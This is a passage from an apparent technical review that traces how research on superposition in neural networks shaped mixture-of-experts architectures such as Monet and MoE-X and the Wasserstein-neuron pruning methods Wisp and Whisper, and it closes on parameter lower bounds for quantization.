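The measure may also exaggerate the fall. The group describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight in the output. Across all experts, the probabilities sum to k and the weights sum to 1, so the two descriptions agree only when k is 1. If pₑ is the average weight, a mixture with five active experts scores a fifth as much as one with a single active expert, even if the experts' matrices are equally crowded.

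A second experiment did vary the share of active experts. It used networks with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert, and one active expert out of at most three. It also varied feature sparsity and the importance of the last feature, as in the 2022 phase diagram. The ordinary networks reproduced that diagram's sharp boundaries. In the mixtures, most changes were gradual, but at feature sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, some mixtures settled on different arrangements at neighboring points.

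The 2022 hope of eliminating superposition depended on such boundaries. If mixture-of-experts models have none, designers may only be able to reduce superposition gradually. However, the experiment kept the number of active parameters fixed, so each added expert increased the total number of parameters. That larger total could explain the reduction in superposition.

The group trained 100 small mixture-of-experts models, each with ten experts, from random starting weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented all their features in superposition. Assigning each expert a set of features at the start of training reduced that number to 335.

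Routing is also easier in the toy model than in a language model, because the toy router receives the full list of features before any compression. In a transformer, the router and the experts read the residual stream, where the features may already overlap. Adding experts gives the model more neurons but does not widen the residual stream, so it does not directly reduce superposition there.

### Testing single neurons in language models

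Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested the prediction in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) on six mixture-of-experts models and six ordinary language models. They used 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and general text, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a token is part of a fraction.

The dataset for each concept contained 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. A simple classifier was trained to recognize the concept from a single neuron, the one whose average activation differed most between the two halves. A quarter of the tokens were held out for testing. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tokens that are correct with the share of true examples that the classifier finds. The process was repeated with up to 64 neurons. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model has concentrated the concept in that neuron.

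Herbst and colleagues tested every layer of each model and every expert in the mixtures, then kept the best result for each concept. The mixtures did better in all four categories, and the gap was widest for single neurons, where their experts often had nearly perfect scores. OLMoE-1B-7B, which activates about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, beat the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Scores also tended to rise with expert sparsity. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%.

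### How well matched the models were

The group matched models by active parameters and chose pairs from the same family where possible. The OLMo comparison also controls for total parameters, but the two models still differ greatly in their number of neurons. Based on the published dimensions, OLMoE has 65,536 neurons per layer and about 1.05 million overall, while OLMo-7B has 11,008 per layer and about 350,000 overall. A search for the best neuron therefore has three times as many candidates in OLMoE.

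The test also treated the two kinds of model differently, because for a mixture it used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert in question. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router had therefore already acted as a coarse filter. They balanced the examples before this filtering, so an expert could receive mostly examples of the concept. If 90% of its tokens were examples, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would have an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. An expert could therefore score well because of the router, even if none of its neurons was monosemantic.

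Filtering also leaves fewer tokens for each expert in the sparser models, which have more experts to try.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Experts in the whole model | Average tokens per expert, from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 313 |

For Qwen3, that leaves about 78 test tokens per expert. The best of 6,144 scores on such small samples is probably partly luck, and Herbst and colleagues don't describe using separate data to choose the expert. This bias grows with expert sparsity, so it could produce some of the trend they report. A fairer test would use the same filtered tokens for the ordinary model's neurons, and would select the best neuron on one set of data before scoring it on another.

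The choice of concepts also matters, because many of the 58 are common, such as nouns and capital letters, and superposition should mainly affect rare features. A neuron that detects verbs and also responds to an unrelated rare topic would still score well, because few test tokens would involve that topic. The results fit the 2022 prediction, but they are stronger evidence that experts contain good detectors for common concepts than that those detectors respond to nothing else.

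### Experts with several jobs

An expert could have monosemantic neurons without being monosemantic as a whole. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do have coherent roles, but that these are narrower than a subject such as biology. One expert in OLMoE, for example, mostly closes brackets in LaTeX. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert in selected layers of three mixture-of-experts models, then asked it to pick out the text that matched each description. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

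Ye and colleagues, however, examined six mixture-of-experts models with 32 to 128 experts per layer and concluded that individual experts remain polysemantic. They argue that the router's choice at each layer is coarse and depends heavily on a small part of the residual stream. In most cases, a probe that read only the most active 2% of dimensions predicted the top-ranked expert 38–78% of the time, compared with 1–4% for random dimensions.

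A token's path through several layers was more informative. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert at every layer from 8 to 16 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for "blood lipids" and the Spanish for "fat". Another contained words for "overseas" in English and Chinese. *RouterInterp*, a study of the same model, proposes that each expert specializes in several separate, fine-grained features instead of one broad domain.

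The findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues based each description on 20 passages, drawn at random from the 40, out of about 62,500, in which the expert had the largest effect. An expert can have one obvious role in those passages and several others in the rest. The 2022 argument is about how many features share a neuron, so it does not depend on each expert having a single role.

### Monet

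Some researchers have designed new mixture-of-experts models, hoping to make the experts monosemantic. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) cite the 2022 paper and attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition. They argue that ordinary mixtures have too few experts to separate unrelated concepts. Superposition research therefore had a traceable influence on their design.

Their model has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory. An earlier design called PEER, whose experts have one neuron each, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half:

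Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ.

The first half, Uᵢ and bᵢ, turns the input into a few neuron activations through the nonlinear function σ. The second half, Vⱼ and cⱼ, turns those activations into an output. This is the "horizontal" version, and a "vertical" version divides each expert into left and right halves.

The expert count is therefore the number of possible combinations of halves. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each first half has 16 neurons, which gives the layer 8,192 neurons, or four times the number of dimensions, as in many ordinary transformers. Monet also computes all the halves for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero, because picking out different combinations for each token would be slow. A forward pass took 8% more computation than in the ordinary model used for comparison when Monet reused each choice of experts for four layers, and 29% more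 when it chose experts separately at every layer.

Monet skips no neurons, so it does not save computation as Elhage and colleagues had in mind, or at all. If it reduces superposition, it must do so in another way, perhaps through selective routing that keeps unrelated features from being active together.

Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary LLaMA models at three sizes, from about 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Monet's vertical version averaged 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points lower than LLaMA on eight benchmarks, and its horizontal version about two points lower, without worked examples in the prompt. Monet had slightly more parameters at each size.

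To test whether the experts had specialized, the group deleted those most associated with one subject and measured the change in accuracy on that subject and others. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on chemistry questions and by an average of 0.3 points on other subjects. Deleting the law experts lowered accuracy on law by only 0.8 points. The scores had little room to fall, because the model began at 29.6% in chemistry and guessing would give about 25%. The results were clearer for a version trained on code. Deleting its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other programming languages.

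These experiments show that Monet separates some broad subjects and languages well enough to remove them. An expert that handled several unrelated chemical concepts would pass the same test, so the experiments do not establish that each expert has a single meaning.

### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) drew more directly on the toy models in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They hypothesized that layers with many neurons, few of them active at a time, would be easier to interpret because they minimize superposition. They first tested this in small language models trained on chess game records, where the board position provides a known set of features. Adding neurons made the models more interpretable, and reducing the number of active neurons usually did too, although the sparsest setting was not always the best.

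A mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to a single wide layer with sparse activations. Multiplying each expert's activations by its router weight and concatenating the results gives one long vector, in which the unselected experts contribute only zeros. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each and two experts active, the combined layer has 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active.

MoE-X, their design, makes two changes to reduce this number further. It uses ReLU inside the experts, and its router favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router makes an estimate. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from a normal distribution. A neuron's input then has a mean μ and standard deviation σ that the router can calculate cheaply, and the expected number of active neurons among D is

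D × Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The new router reduced the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

Yang and colleagues compared several designs on chess, using ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the board, such as a white knight on a certain square. Reconstruction measures how well reliable neurons together recover the whole position. Higher is better for both.

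| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary model with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model accounts for nearly all the improvement in coverage, and MoE-X's special features mainly improve reconstruction. As in the language-model study, the mixtures offered more neurons to choose from, 16,384 against 4,096. Monet scored below the ordinary model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its shared halves prevent the experts from working independently. Park and colleagues claim that Monet's experts are monosemantic, but the test scored neurons, so it may miss what Monet does well.

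MoE-X's results also depended heavily on how training started. Yang and colleagues built the MoE-X model in the table from a trained ordinary model, reasoning that each expert in a mixture otherwise gets too little training. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.657 on reconstruction, below the 0.674 of an ordinary model that received extra training. Its coverage score was still higher, at 0.398 against 0.377.

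On a collection of web text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2-style models but used more computation per token. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 with 180 million active parameters, compared with 22.8 and 124 million for the GPT-2-style model. The medium MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.8 with 555 million active parameters, compared with 17.2 and 354 million. MoE-X was worse than a standard mixture-of-experts model at the small size, where the standard model had a perplexity of 18.4, and better at the medium size, where it had 15.4. These results suggest that MoE-X's changes do little harm to perplexity compared with other mixture-of-experts models, but they don't show that it outperforms a GPT-2-style model at equal computation.

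### Expert counts and later use

None of this research establishes how many experts a developer should use. The 2022 argument gives only a direction for changing that number, and it doesn't account for memory use, communication between chips or uneven use of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a mixture that avoids superposition entirely by having one expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

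The evidence is mixed on whether activating a smaller share of experts makes a model more interpretable. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that activate a smaller share, and suggest that the industry's move towards sparser mixtures of experts is making models more monosemantic. In chess models, Yang and colleagues found that interpretability improved as they activated one, two and then four experts, although this also increased the computation. Park and colleagues used 262,144 experts at every model size, so their results do not show whether fewer would have worked as well. To recommend a share, researchers would have to vary it while holding computation, total parameters and training data fixed, and measure both superposition and loss.

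Herbst and colleagues note that developers adopt mixtures of experts mainly for computational efficiency. If so, developers arrived at these designs independently of research on superposition, whatever effect the designs have on it. The reasons developers give for the number of experts in particular released models are separate evidence.

Other researchers have made limited use of Monet and MoE-X. Yang and colleagues used Monet as a baseline, and *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites both designs. The clearest attempt to extend either one is *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author is building on PEER and Monet, and uses the post to report progress and ask for collaborators.

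## Pruning methods that came out of work on polysemantic neurons

Researchers have to train a new architecture before they can test it, so most of the designs described so far exist only as small models. Pruning can start from a model that someone else has already trained. One-shot pruning takes the least compute because it involves no further training. Researchers run a small sample of text through the model, record the inputs to each layer, and use them to choose which weights to set to zero. A university group can therefore try a new method on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

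A group based mostly at MIT began by studying individual neurons and went on to test new pruning methods on large models. Its members include Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, whose lower bounds limit how far anyone can compress a model but don't show which weights to remove. Another member, Dan Alistarh, helped create SparseGPT, a standard pruning method. Because the group borrows some of its vocabulary from superposition research, its work is the strongest candidate for a traceable link from that research to a method for compressing large models.

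### Entangled neurons

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues published *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* in 2024 and a revised version, *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, in 2025. In this work, a neuron is one row of a weight matrix, and its output is the weighted sum of its inputs before any nonlinear function. They call a neuron more entangled the more varied the mixtures of input features it has to process.

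Over many tokens, most neurons' outputs follow roughly a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. But every feed-forward block that the group examined also had a few neurons with strikingly irregular distributions. To measure the irregularity, the group rescaled each neuron's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q)| dq

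Here F⁻¹(q) is the value below which a fraction q of the neuron's outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the same for the Gaussian. The formula gives the average distance the outputs would have to move to make their distribution Gaussian. A neuron with Gaussian outputs has W = 0, while one whose rescaled outputs are −1 half the time and 1 the other half has W ≈ 0.54.

The Gaussian is a useful reference because removing weights from a neuron makes its output distribution more Gaussian. A neuron with an irregular output distribution therefore has more to lose. These neurons also seem to compute something harder, because they give very different outputs for some pairs of similar inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, one such neuron's outputs for two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 sometimes differed by more than half its output range. The gap between two outputs is w·(x₁ − x₂), where w is the neuron's weight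 vector. When the inputs are nearly the same, the gap depends on a small difference between them, and removing the wrong weights can erase the gap.

The group calls the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons. It also measures mapping difficulty by taking random pairs of inputs, dividing the gap between the outputs by the gap between the inputs (after rescaling both), and averaging the ratios. The two measures are strongly correlated.

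Neither of them measures polysemanticity directly. A sum of many small, independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian, so a neuron that mixed many features in similar amounts could have a very low Wasserstein distance, while one that responded sharply to a single feature could have a high one.

### How much these neurons matter

Sawmya and colleagues pruned only the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in each feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. This made the model much worse than pruning the same number of random neurons did, and the difference grew as they removed more weights.

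A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set the negative outputs of selected neurons to zero instead of pruning. Doing this to the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance raised perplexity as much as doing it to the 20% to 50% with the lowest, depending on the model. The high-distance neurons mattered most for grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing them raised the error rate on eight other benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the larger, low-distance group.

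Sawmya and colleagues found that leaving these neurons unpruned made Llama 2 7B perform worse than pruning them along with the rest. With 80% of the weights removed overall, protecting the top 3% of neurons raised perplexity from 33.3 to 40.4, and protecting the top 10% raised it to 79.5. Protecting 10% meant pruning the other 90% of neurons to about 89% sparsity to keep the same total, which did more harm than the protection prevented.

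Existing pruning methods give Wasserstein neurons no special treatment. Their weights are no larger than average, and in one layer of Pythia 1.4B, SparseGPT removed about 6% more weights from them than from a typical neuron. The group suggested that future methods should account for entanglement.

### Sparse Expansion

Sparse Expansion, the group's first method, sorts a layer's inputs into clusters, usually 16, and makes a copy of the layer's weights for each. It then uses SparseGPT to prune each copy for the inputs in its cluster. When the model runs, a simple router sends each input to the copy for the nearest cluster. The result resembles a mixture of experts, but neither the experts nor the router need to be trained.

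Sparse Expansion gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.58 with half the weights in the feed-forward blocks removed, compared with 5.71 for ordinary SparseGPT and 5.12 for the unpruned model. The gain was larger under 2:4 sparsity, where two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can exploit. In that case, perplexity fell from 6.98 to 6.45.

Sawmya and colleagues attribute this to disentanglement, since each copy of a neuron receives only part of the original range of inputs. In support, they found that the Wasserstein distance predicted which neurons improved most better than the mean or variance of the outputs did. Almost every neuron improved, which they take to mean that all neurons are somewhat entangled. But a few weights are also easier to fit to a narrow group of inputs than to a broad one, which could explain the widespread improvement too.

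Sparse Expansion reduces computation but requires more storage. Sixteen copies with half their weights removed still hold eight times as many nonzero weights as the original layer. In speed tests on single layers, with the weights also reduced to 4 bits, it ran 1.5 to 4.8 times faster than an uncompressed layer. A layer with the same compression but no routing ran 1.1 to 3.1 times faster than Sparse Expansion. In later work, the group treats Sparse Expansion more as a tool for analysis than as a practical pruning method.

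### The two baselines

That later work modifies two widely used methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Both score every weight and remove the lowest-scoring ones. In the formulas below, X is a table of the layer's inputs for the sample text, with one row per input dimension and one column per token, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to neuron i.

Wanda comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). Its score is

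|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

the size of the weight times the overall size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, so it survives ahead of a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same neuron, and leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, tries to keep the layer's outputs as close as possible to the originals. If Ŵ is the pruned matrix, it aims to minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖². The score is

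Wᵢⱼ² / [(H + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = XXᵀ,

where λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix H records how the inputs vary together. If the other inputs nearly determine input j, other weights can make up for the loss of Wᵢⱼ, and its score is low. As SparseGPT removes weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. This makes it more accurate than Wanda and about seven times slower.

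### Replacing inputs with differences

*The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that Wasserstein neurons separate similar inputs. It argues that a pruning method should preserve the differences between a layer's outputs, and that Wanda and SparseGPT focus too much on the outputs themselves.

Their simplest method, Wisp, shuffles the tokens within each passage of sample text and subtracts the shuffled table from the original:

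ΔX = X − X_π

Each column of ΔX is the difference between two randomly paired inputs. Wisp then uses Wanda's score with ΔX in place of X:

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖ΔXⱼ‖₂

Suppose one input to a neuron is 10 for every token and another alternates between 1 and −1. Over four tokens, their L2 norms are 20 and 2, so with equal weights Wanda scores the constant input ten times higher. Wisp scores it zero because a constant input doesn't help distinguish tokens. Removing its weight shifts all of the neuron's outputs by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

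Whisper makes a similar change to SparseGPT. In place of H, it uses a mixture:

H̃ = γH + (1 − γ)(μ/μ_Δ)H_Δ, with H_Δ = ΔXΔXᵀ

The factor μ/μ_Δ brings the two matrices to the same scale, and γ is 0.01. Setting γ to 1 would reproduce SparseGPT. Kong and colleagues kept a little of H because preserving only the differences let the average outputs drift too far from their original values. In their tests, perplexity began to rise again when γ fell below about 0.001.

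The third method, Wisp+, makes a separate choice of pairs for each neuron. For neuron i and a pair of inputs that differ by Δx, it calculates

r = |wᵢ·Δx| / ‖Δx‖₂,

the separation in output per unit of distance between the inputs. It keeps the 0.5% of pairs with the highest r, about 20 for a passage of 4,096 tokens. The score of Wᵢⱼ is then |Wᵢⱼ| times the average size of the difference in input j over those pairs. Like Wanda and Wisp, Wisp+ does not adjust the surviving weights.

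All three methods apply only to the gate and up matrices, where Wasserstein neurons are most common. In Llama's feed-forward blocks, both matrices take their input from the residual stream. The block applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result by the up matrix's output, then a "down" matrix maps the product back to the residual stream. Kong and colleagues kept Wanda or SparseGPT for the down matrix and the attention layers.

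### Results on models up to 405 billion parameters

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without pruning, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.12 and Llama 3.1 405B has a perplexity of 1.34.

| Method | 7B, 50% removed | 7B, 2:4 | 7B, 65% removed | 405B, 50% removed | 405B, 2:4 | 405B, 65% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 6.31 | 10.53 | 18.81 | 2.75 | 4.60 | 5.64 |
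| Wisp | 6.25 | 9.52 | 14.61 | 2.73 | 4.53 | 5.51 |
| Wisp+ | 6.25 | 9.20 | 13.17 | 2.72 | 4.50 | 5.48 |
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 8.18 | 10.64 | 2.59 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Whisper | 6.04 | 7.56 | 9.46 | 2.57 | 4.06 | 4.68 |

Whisper had a lower perplexity than SparseGPT for all six Llama models at all three settings, and also for models from the Mistral, Qwen and Granite families. The improvement is small at the sparsity levels where the pruned model remains close to the original. With half the weights removed from the 7B model, Whisper's perplexity is 0.05 lower than SparseGPT's, which is about 5% of the increase that SparseGPT causes. At 65% sparsity, it is 1.18 lower, about a fifth of the increase, but still nearly twice the perplexity of the unpruned model.

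Scores on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, follow the same pattern. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.4% with SparseGPT and 48.6% with Whisper at 50% sparsity, and 38.4% and 39.7% at 65% sparsity. The unpruned model averaged 53.2%. The gain at 65% was larger for Llama 2 70B, which averaged 55.8% with SparseGPT, 57.7% with Whisper and 65.2% unpruned. Whisper had the best average in every setting except Llama 2 13B at 50%, where Wisp and Wisp+ were slightly ahead.

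The alternative to running a pruned large model is often running a smaller unpruned one. Unpruned Llama 3.1 70B has a perplexity of 2.64. The 405B model with half its weights removed scores only slightly better, at 2.57, and has almost three times as many nonzero weights as the 70B model. With 65% removed, it has about twice as many and a much worse perplexity of 4.68. Whisper improves one-shot pruning, but on this measure a heavily pruned model is still not a good substitute for a smaller one.

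Kong and colleagues also took their sample text from the training portion of WikiText-2. This probably makes all the methods look better on the WikiText-2 test, but it doesn't obviously favor any one of them.

### A stronger optimizer

ALPS (Meng et al., 2024) has the same aim as SparseGPT but searches much longer for the best combination of weights to keep and values to give them. Kong and colleagues compared ALPS with Whisper and also combined the two by using H̃ inside ALPS.

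| Method | 7B, 50% removed | 7B, 65% removed | 70B, 50% removed | 70B, 65% removed | Time to prune 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 10.64 | 3.81 | 5.22 | 55 minutes |
| Whisper | 6.04 | 9.46 | 3.77 | 4.83 | 59 minutes |
| ALPS | 5.88 | 8.24 | 3.74 | 4.80 | 4.8 hours |
| ALPS with Whisper | 5.89 | 7.94 | 3.72 | 4.66 | 4.9 hours |

On the 7B model at 65% sparsity, ALPS's longer search lowers SparseGPT's perplexity by 2.40, twice as much as Whisper's new matrix does. Whisper compares better on the 70B model, where it nearly matches ALPS in a fifth of the time. Adding Whisper's matrix to ALPS lowers perplexity by a further 0.30 in the same 7B setting, and the combination beat plain ALPS in eight of the nine settings tested on Llama 2. Using differences therefore helps even with a strong optimizer, though less than it does with SparseGPT.

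The group ran a similar test with RIA, a refinement of Wanda that also considers each weight's size relative to the others in its row and column. Wisp and Wisp+ improved RIA in all nine settings. On the 7B model at 65% sparsity, perplexity fell from 18.2 to 15.8 with Wisp and to 14.5 with Wisp+.

### Where the gains come from

If differences matter because of Wasserstein neurons, the new scores should help most in the matrices that contain those neurons. Kong and colleagues tested this by pruning one part of Llama 2 7B at a time to 2:4 sparsity.

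| Part pruned | Wanda | Wisp | Wisp+ | SparseGPT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 5.84 | 5.82 | 5.72 | 5.46 | 5.42 |
| Up | 5.58 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Gate and up | 6.79 | 6.64 | 6.50 | 6.02 | 5.90 |
| Down | 5.63 | 5.68 | 5.73 | 5.53 | 5.54 |
| Attention | 6.70 | 6.76 | 6.63 | 5.75 | 5.77 |

The new scores help when applied to the gate and up matrices together, but make the down matrix worse. This broadly fits the presence of Wasserstein neurons in both the gate and up matrices, except that applying the scores to the up matrix alone gains almost nothing.

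Wisp+ allows a closer test because it treats each neuron separately. It preserved the mapping difficulty of Wasserstein neurons better than the other methods without weight updates, whereas Wisp did little better than Wanda. Kong and colleagues also applied Wisp+ to a growing share of neurons, starting with those highest in mapping difficulty, and used Wisp for the rest. The first neurons added brought the largest gains, and the last fifth brought very little. However, the researchers always added neurons in this order, so the gains might have shrunk in any other order too.

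Some of this agreement follows from the method's design, because Wisp+ selects pairs by the ratio of output gap to input gap, and mapping difficulty is an average of nearly the same ratio. The selection also does not require the inputs to be similar. The ratio r equals the length of wᵢ times the cosine of the angle between wᵢ and Δx, so the distance between the inputs cancels out. Wisp+ therefore picks the pairs whose difference points most nearly along the neuron's weights.

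In another experiment, the group paired each input with its nearest neighbor instead of a random input, which lowered Wisp's perplexity on the 7B model at 65% sparsity from 14.61 to 14.14. Wisp+ reached 13.17. Pairing similar inputs therefore helps, but choosing pairs separately for each neuron, as Wisp+ does, helps more.

### The same score from statistics alone

Kong and colleagues show that Wisp has a simpler description. The average squared difference between two random entries in a list is twice the list's variance, so

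E‖ΔXⱼ‖² = 2‖Xⱼ − X̄ⱼ‖²,

where E is the average over all shuffles and X̄ⱼ is the mean of input j. With two tokens whose values are 9 and 11, for example, a shuffle either leaves them in place, for a total squared difference of 0, or swaps them, for a total of 8. The average is 4, twice the result of subtracting the mean and squaring. Doubling every score does not change which weights are lowest, so Wisp is in effect Wanda with the mean subtracted from each input.

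The same applies to Whisper. SparseGPT's matrix H is the sum of a part from the mean input and a part from variation around it. Relative to the variation, Whisper gives the mean at most 1% of the weight that SparseGPT does. When Kong and colleagues replaced the random pairs with this direct calculation, perplexity changed by no more than 0.05 in any of their 18 comparisons.

Some engineers had thought of subtracting the mean before the first paper on Wasserstein neurons appeared. In December 2023, An, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* that many of the inputs to Llama's layers barely change from one sample to another. Their method removes whole columns of a weight matrix, scoring each column by the variance of its input times the squared size of its weights. It then adds the removed columns' average contribution back as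 a constant offset. With 20% of LLaMA-7B removed, this gave a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 22.1 for a version of Wanda adapted to remove columns. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the same criterion.

*STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef et al., 2025) derives the score that Wisp approximates. Removing the weight W from an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ causes an expected squared error of (σ² + μ²)W², and ranking weights by this error gives the same order as Wanda. If the layer can add a constant offset of μW, the average output stays the same and the error falls to σ²W². The best score with an offset is therefore σ|W|, which is Wanda's score computed after subtracting the mean from the input.

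Because Wisp adds no offset, this derivation implies that Wanda's score should better preserve each neuron's output when weights are considered one at a time. Wisp nevertheless gave a lower perplexity in nearly every test. This is some evidence for Kong and colleagues' initial idea that the differences between outputs matter more in these layers than their absolute values.

The two groups also disagree about where to subtract the mean. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues subtracted it for the down matrix and the output of the attention layers, and kept Wanda's score for the gate and up matrices. They assumed that the inputs to the gate and up matrices already average zero because they come from a normalization step. If so, the two scores would be identical there, but the results differed in their own tests on LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the gate matrix removed, perplexity was 17.6 with Wanda's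 score and 20.1 with the mean subtracted. For the down matrix, subtracting the mean lowered perplexity from 10.4 to 10.1. Kong and colleagues found instead that subtracting the mean helped for the gate matrix and hurt for the down matrix.

Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues used an offset, different sample text, and one mean for the whole sample, whereas Wisp in effect subtracts a separate mean for each passage. Until someone varies these one at a time, it is hard to tell whether the gate and up matrices need different treatment. If they do, the work on Wasserstein neurons was a correct guide to where the difference lies, although trying the score on each matrix in turn would also have revealed it.

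### How much comes from the toy models

The neuron research's influence on these pruning methods can be traced by the standard used here, because Kong and colleagues write that Wasserstein neurons led them to preserve differences. For Wisp and Whisper, other researchers had already reached the resulting change, or nearly reached it, through ordinary statistics. *The Sparsity Whisperer* cites neither of the earlier papers that subtract the mean, so Kong and colleagues probably arrived at the change independently. Those papers have no equivalent of Wisp+, which needs a different set of pairs for each neuron, and Wisp+ has the best claim to be a product of interpretability research.

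The link from the toy models to Wasserstein neurons is much weaker. In 2024, Sawmya and colleagues cited *Toy Models of Superposition* as an example of research that disentangles networks to find features people can understand, and said they were using disentanglement to improve performance instead. They presented Sparse Expansion first as a way to make models more efficient to run, then offered disentanglement as the reason it worked. Their revised paper cites several more studies of superposition and monosemantic neurons. But neither the Wasserstein distance nor mapping difficulty comes from the toy models, and they did not use the theory to predict which neurons would be hard to prune.

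The concept also changed. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* describes entanglement as an extension of superposition to a "complementary case". In superposition, several features share a neuron, whereas an entangled neuron separates closely related inputs. A neuron could do either without the other. By 2026 the connection had weakened further, and *The Sparsity Whisperer* does not cite the toy-model paper. Superposition research gave this line of work some of its vocabulary and researchers, but the pruning formulas do not depend on it.

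### Routes to practical use

The group has unusually good connections to companies that could use its methods. Shavit works at Red Hat AI as well as MIT. The revised paper on Wasserstein neurons also lists an affiliation with Neural Magic, a company that developed software for running compressed models and that Red Hat has since acquired. One member of the Whisper team works at IBM, Red Hat's parent company, and the tests included IBM's Granite models. The code for Wisp, Wisp+ and Whisper is public. The methods change only how existing pruning programs score weights, so adding them to such a program should take little work.

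These connections make adoption easier, but they do not show that anyone has adopted the methods. Kong and colleagues experimented on models that others had released, and they do not describe a product or a released model that uses their methods. They timed the pruning but not the pruned models, so the savings from running a pruned model remain unmeasured. They also tested only ordinary models and left mixtures of experts for later. They expect their methods to be especially useful for mixtures of experts, because most of the parameters in such a model are in the experts' feed-forward blocks. However, pruning one also means dealing with its router and keeping the load on its experts balanced.

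## Quantization and distillation

Adler and Shavit see their lower bound on computing in superposition as a limit on quantization and distillation as well as pruning, because it applies to the total number of bits in a model's parameters.

### What the parameter bound rules out

Suppose a layer must be able to put eight yes-or-no features into any order, with the order determined only by its parameters. There are 8! = 40,320 orders, and each needs its own parameter setting. Fifteen bits allow only 32,768 settings, so the layer needs at least 16 bits, which two 8-bit weights provide. Rounding both weights to 4 bits leaves 256 settings, so the layer can produce at most 256 orders. Four 4-bit weights would meet the minimum again, because the bound restricts only the total number of bits.

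For a layer of realistic size, the bound is too loose to help a developer choose between 8 and 4 bits. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 134 million bits at 8 bits per weight and 67 million at 4. By the same counting, it could compute at most about 6.3 million pairwise ANDs in a specified order at 8 bits, and 3.3 million at 4. The bound would therefore be a reason to choose 8 bits only if the developer knew that the layer had to compute between 3.3 and 6.3 million features. Nobody can count a trained layer's features that accurately. The trained layer also computes only one function, so rounding does not have to preserve its ability to compute others.

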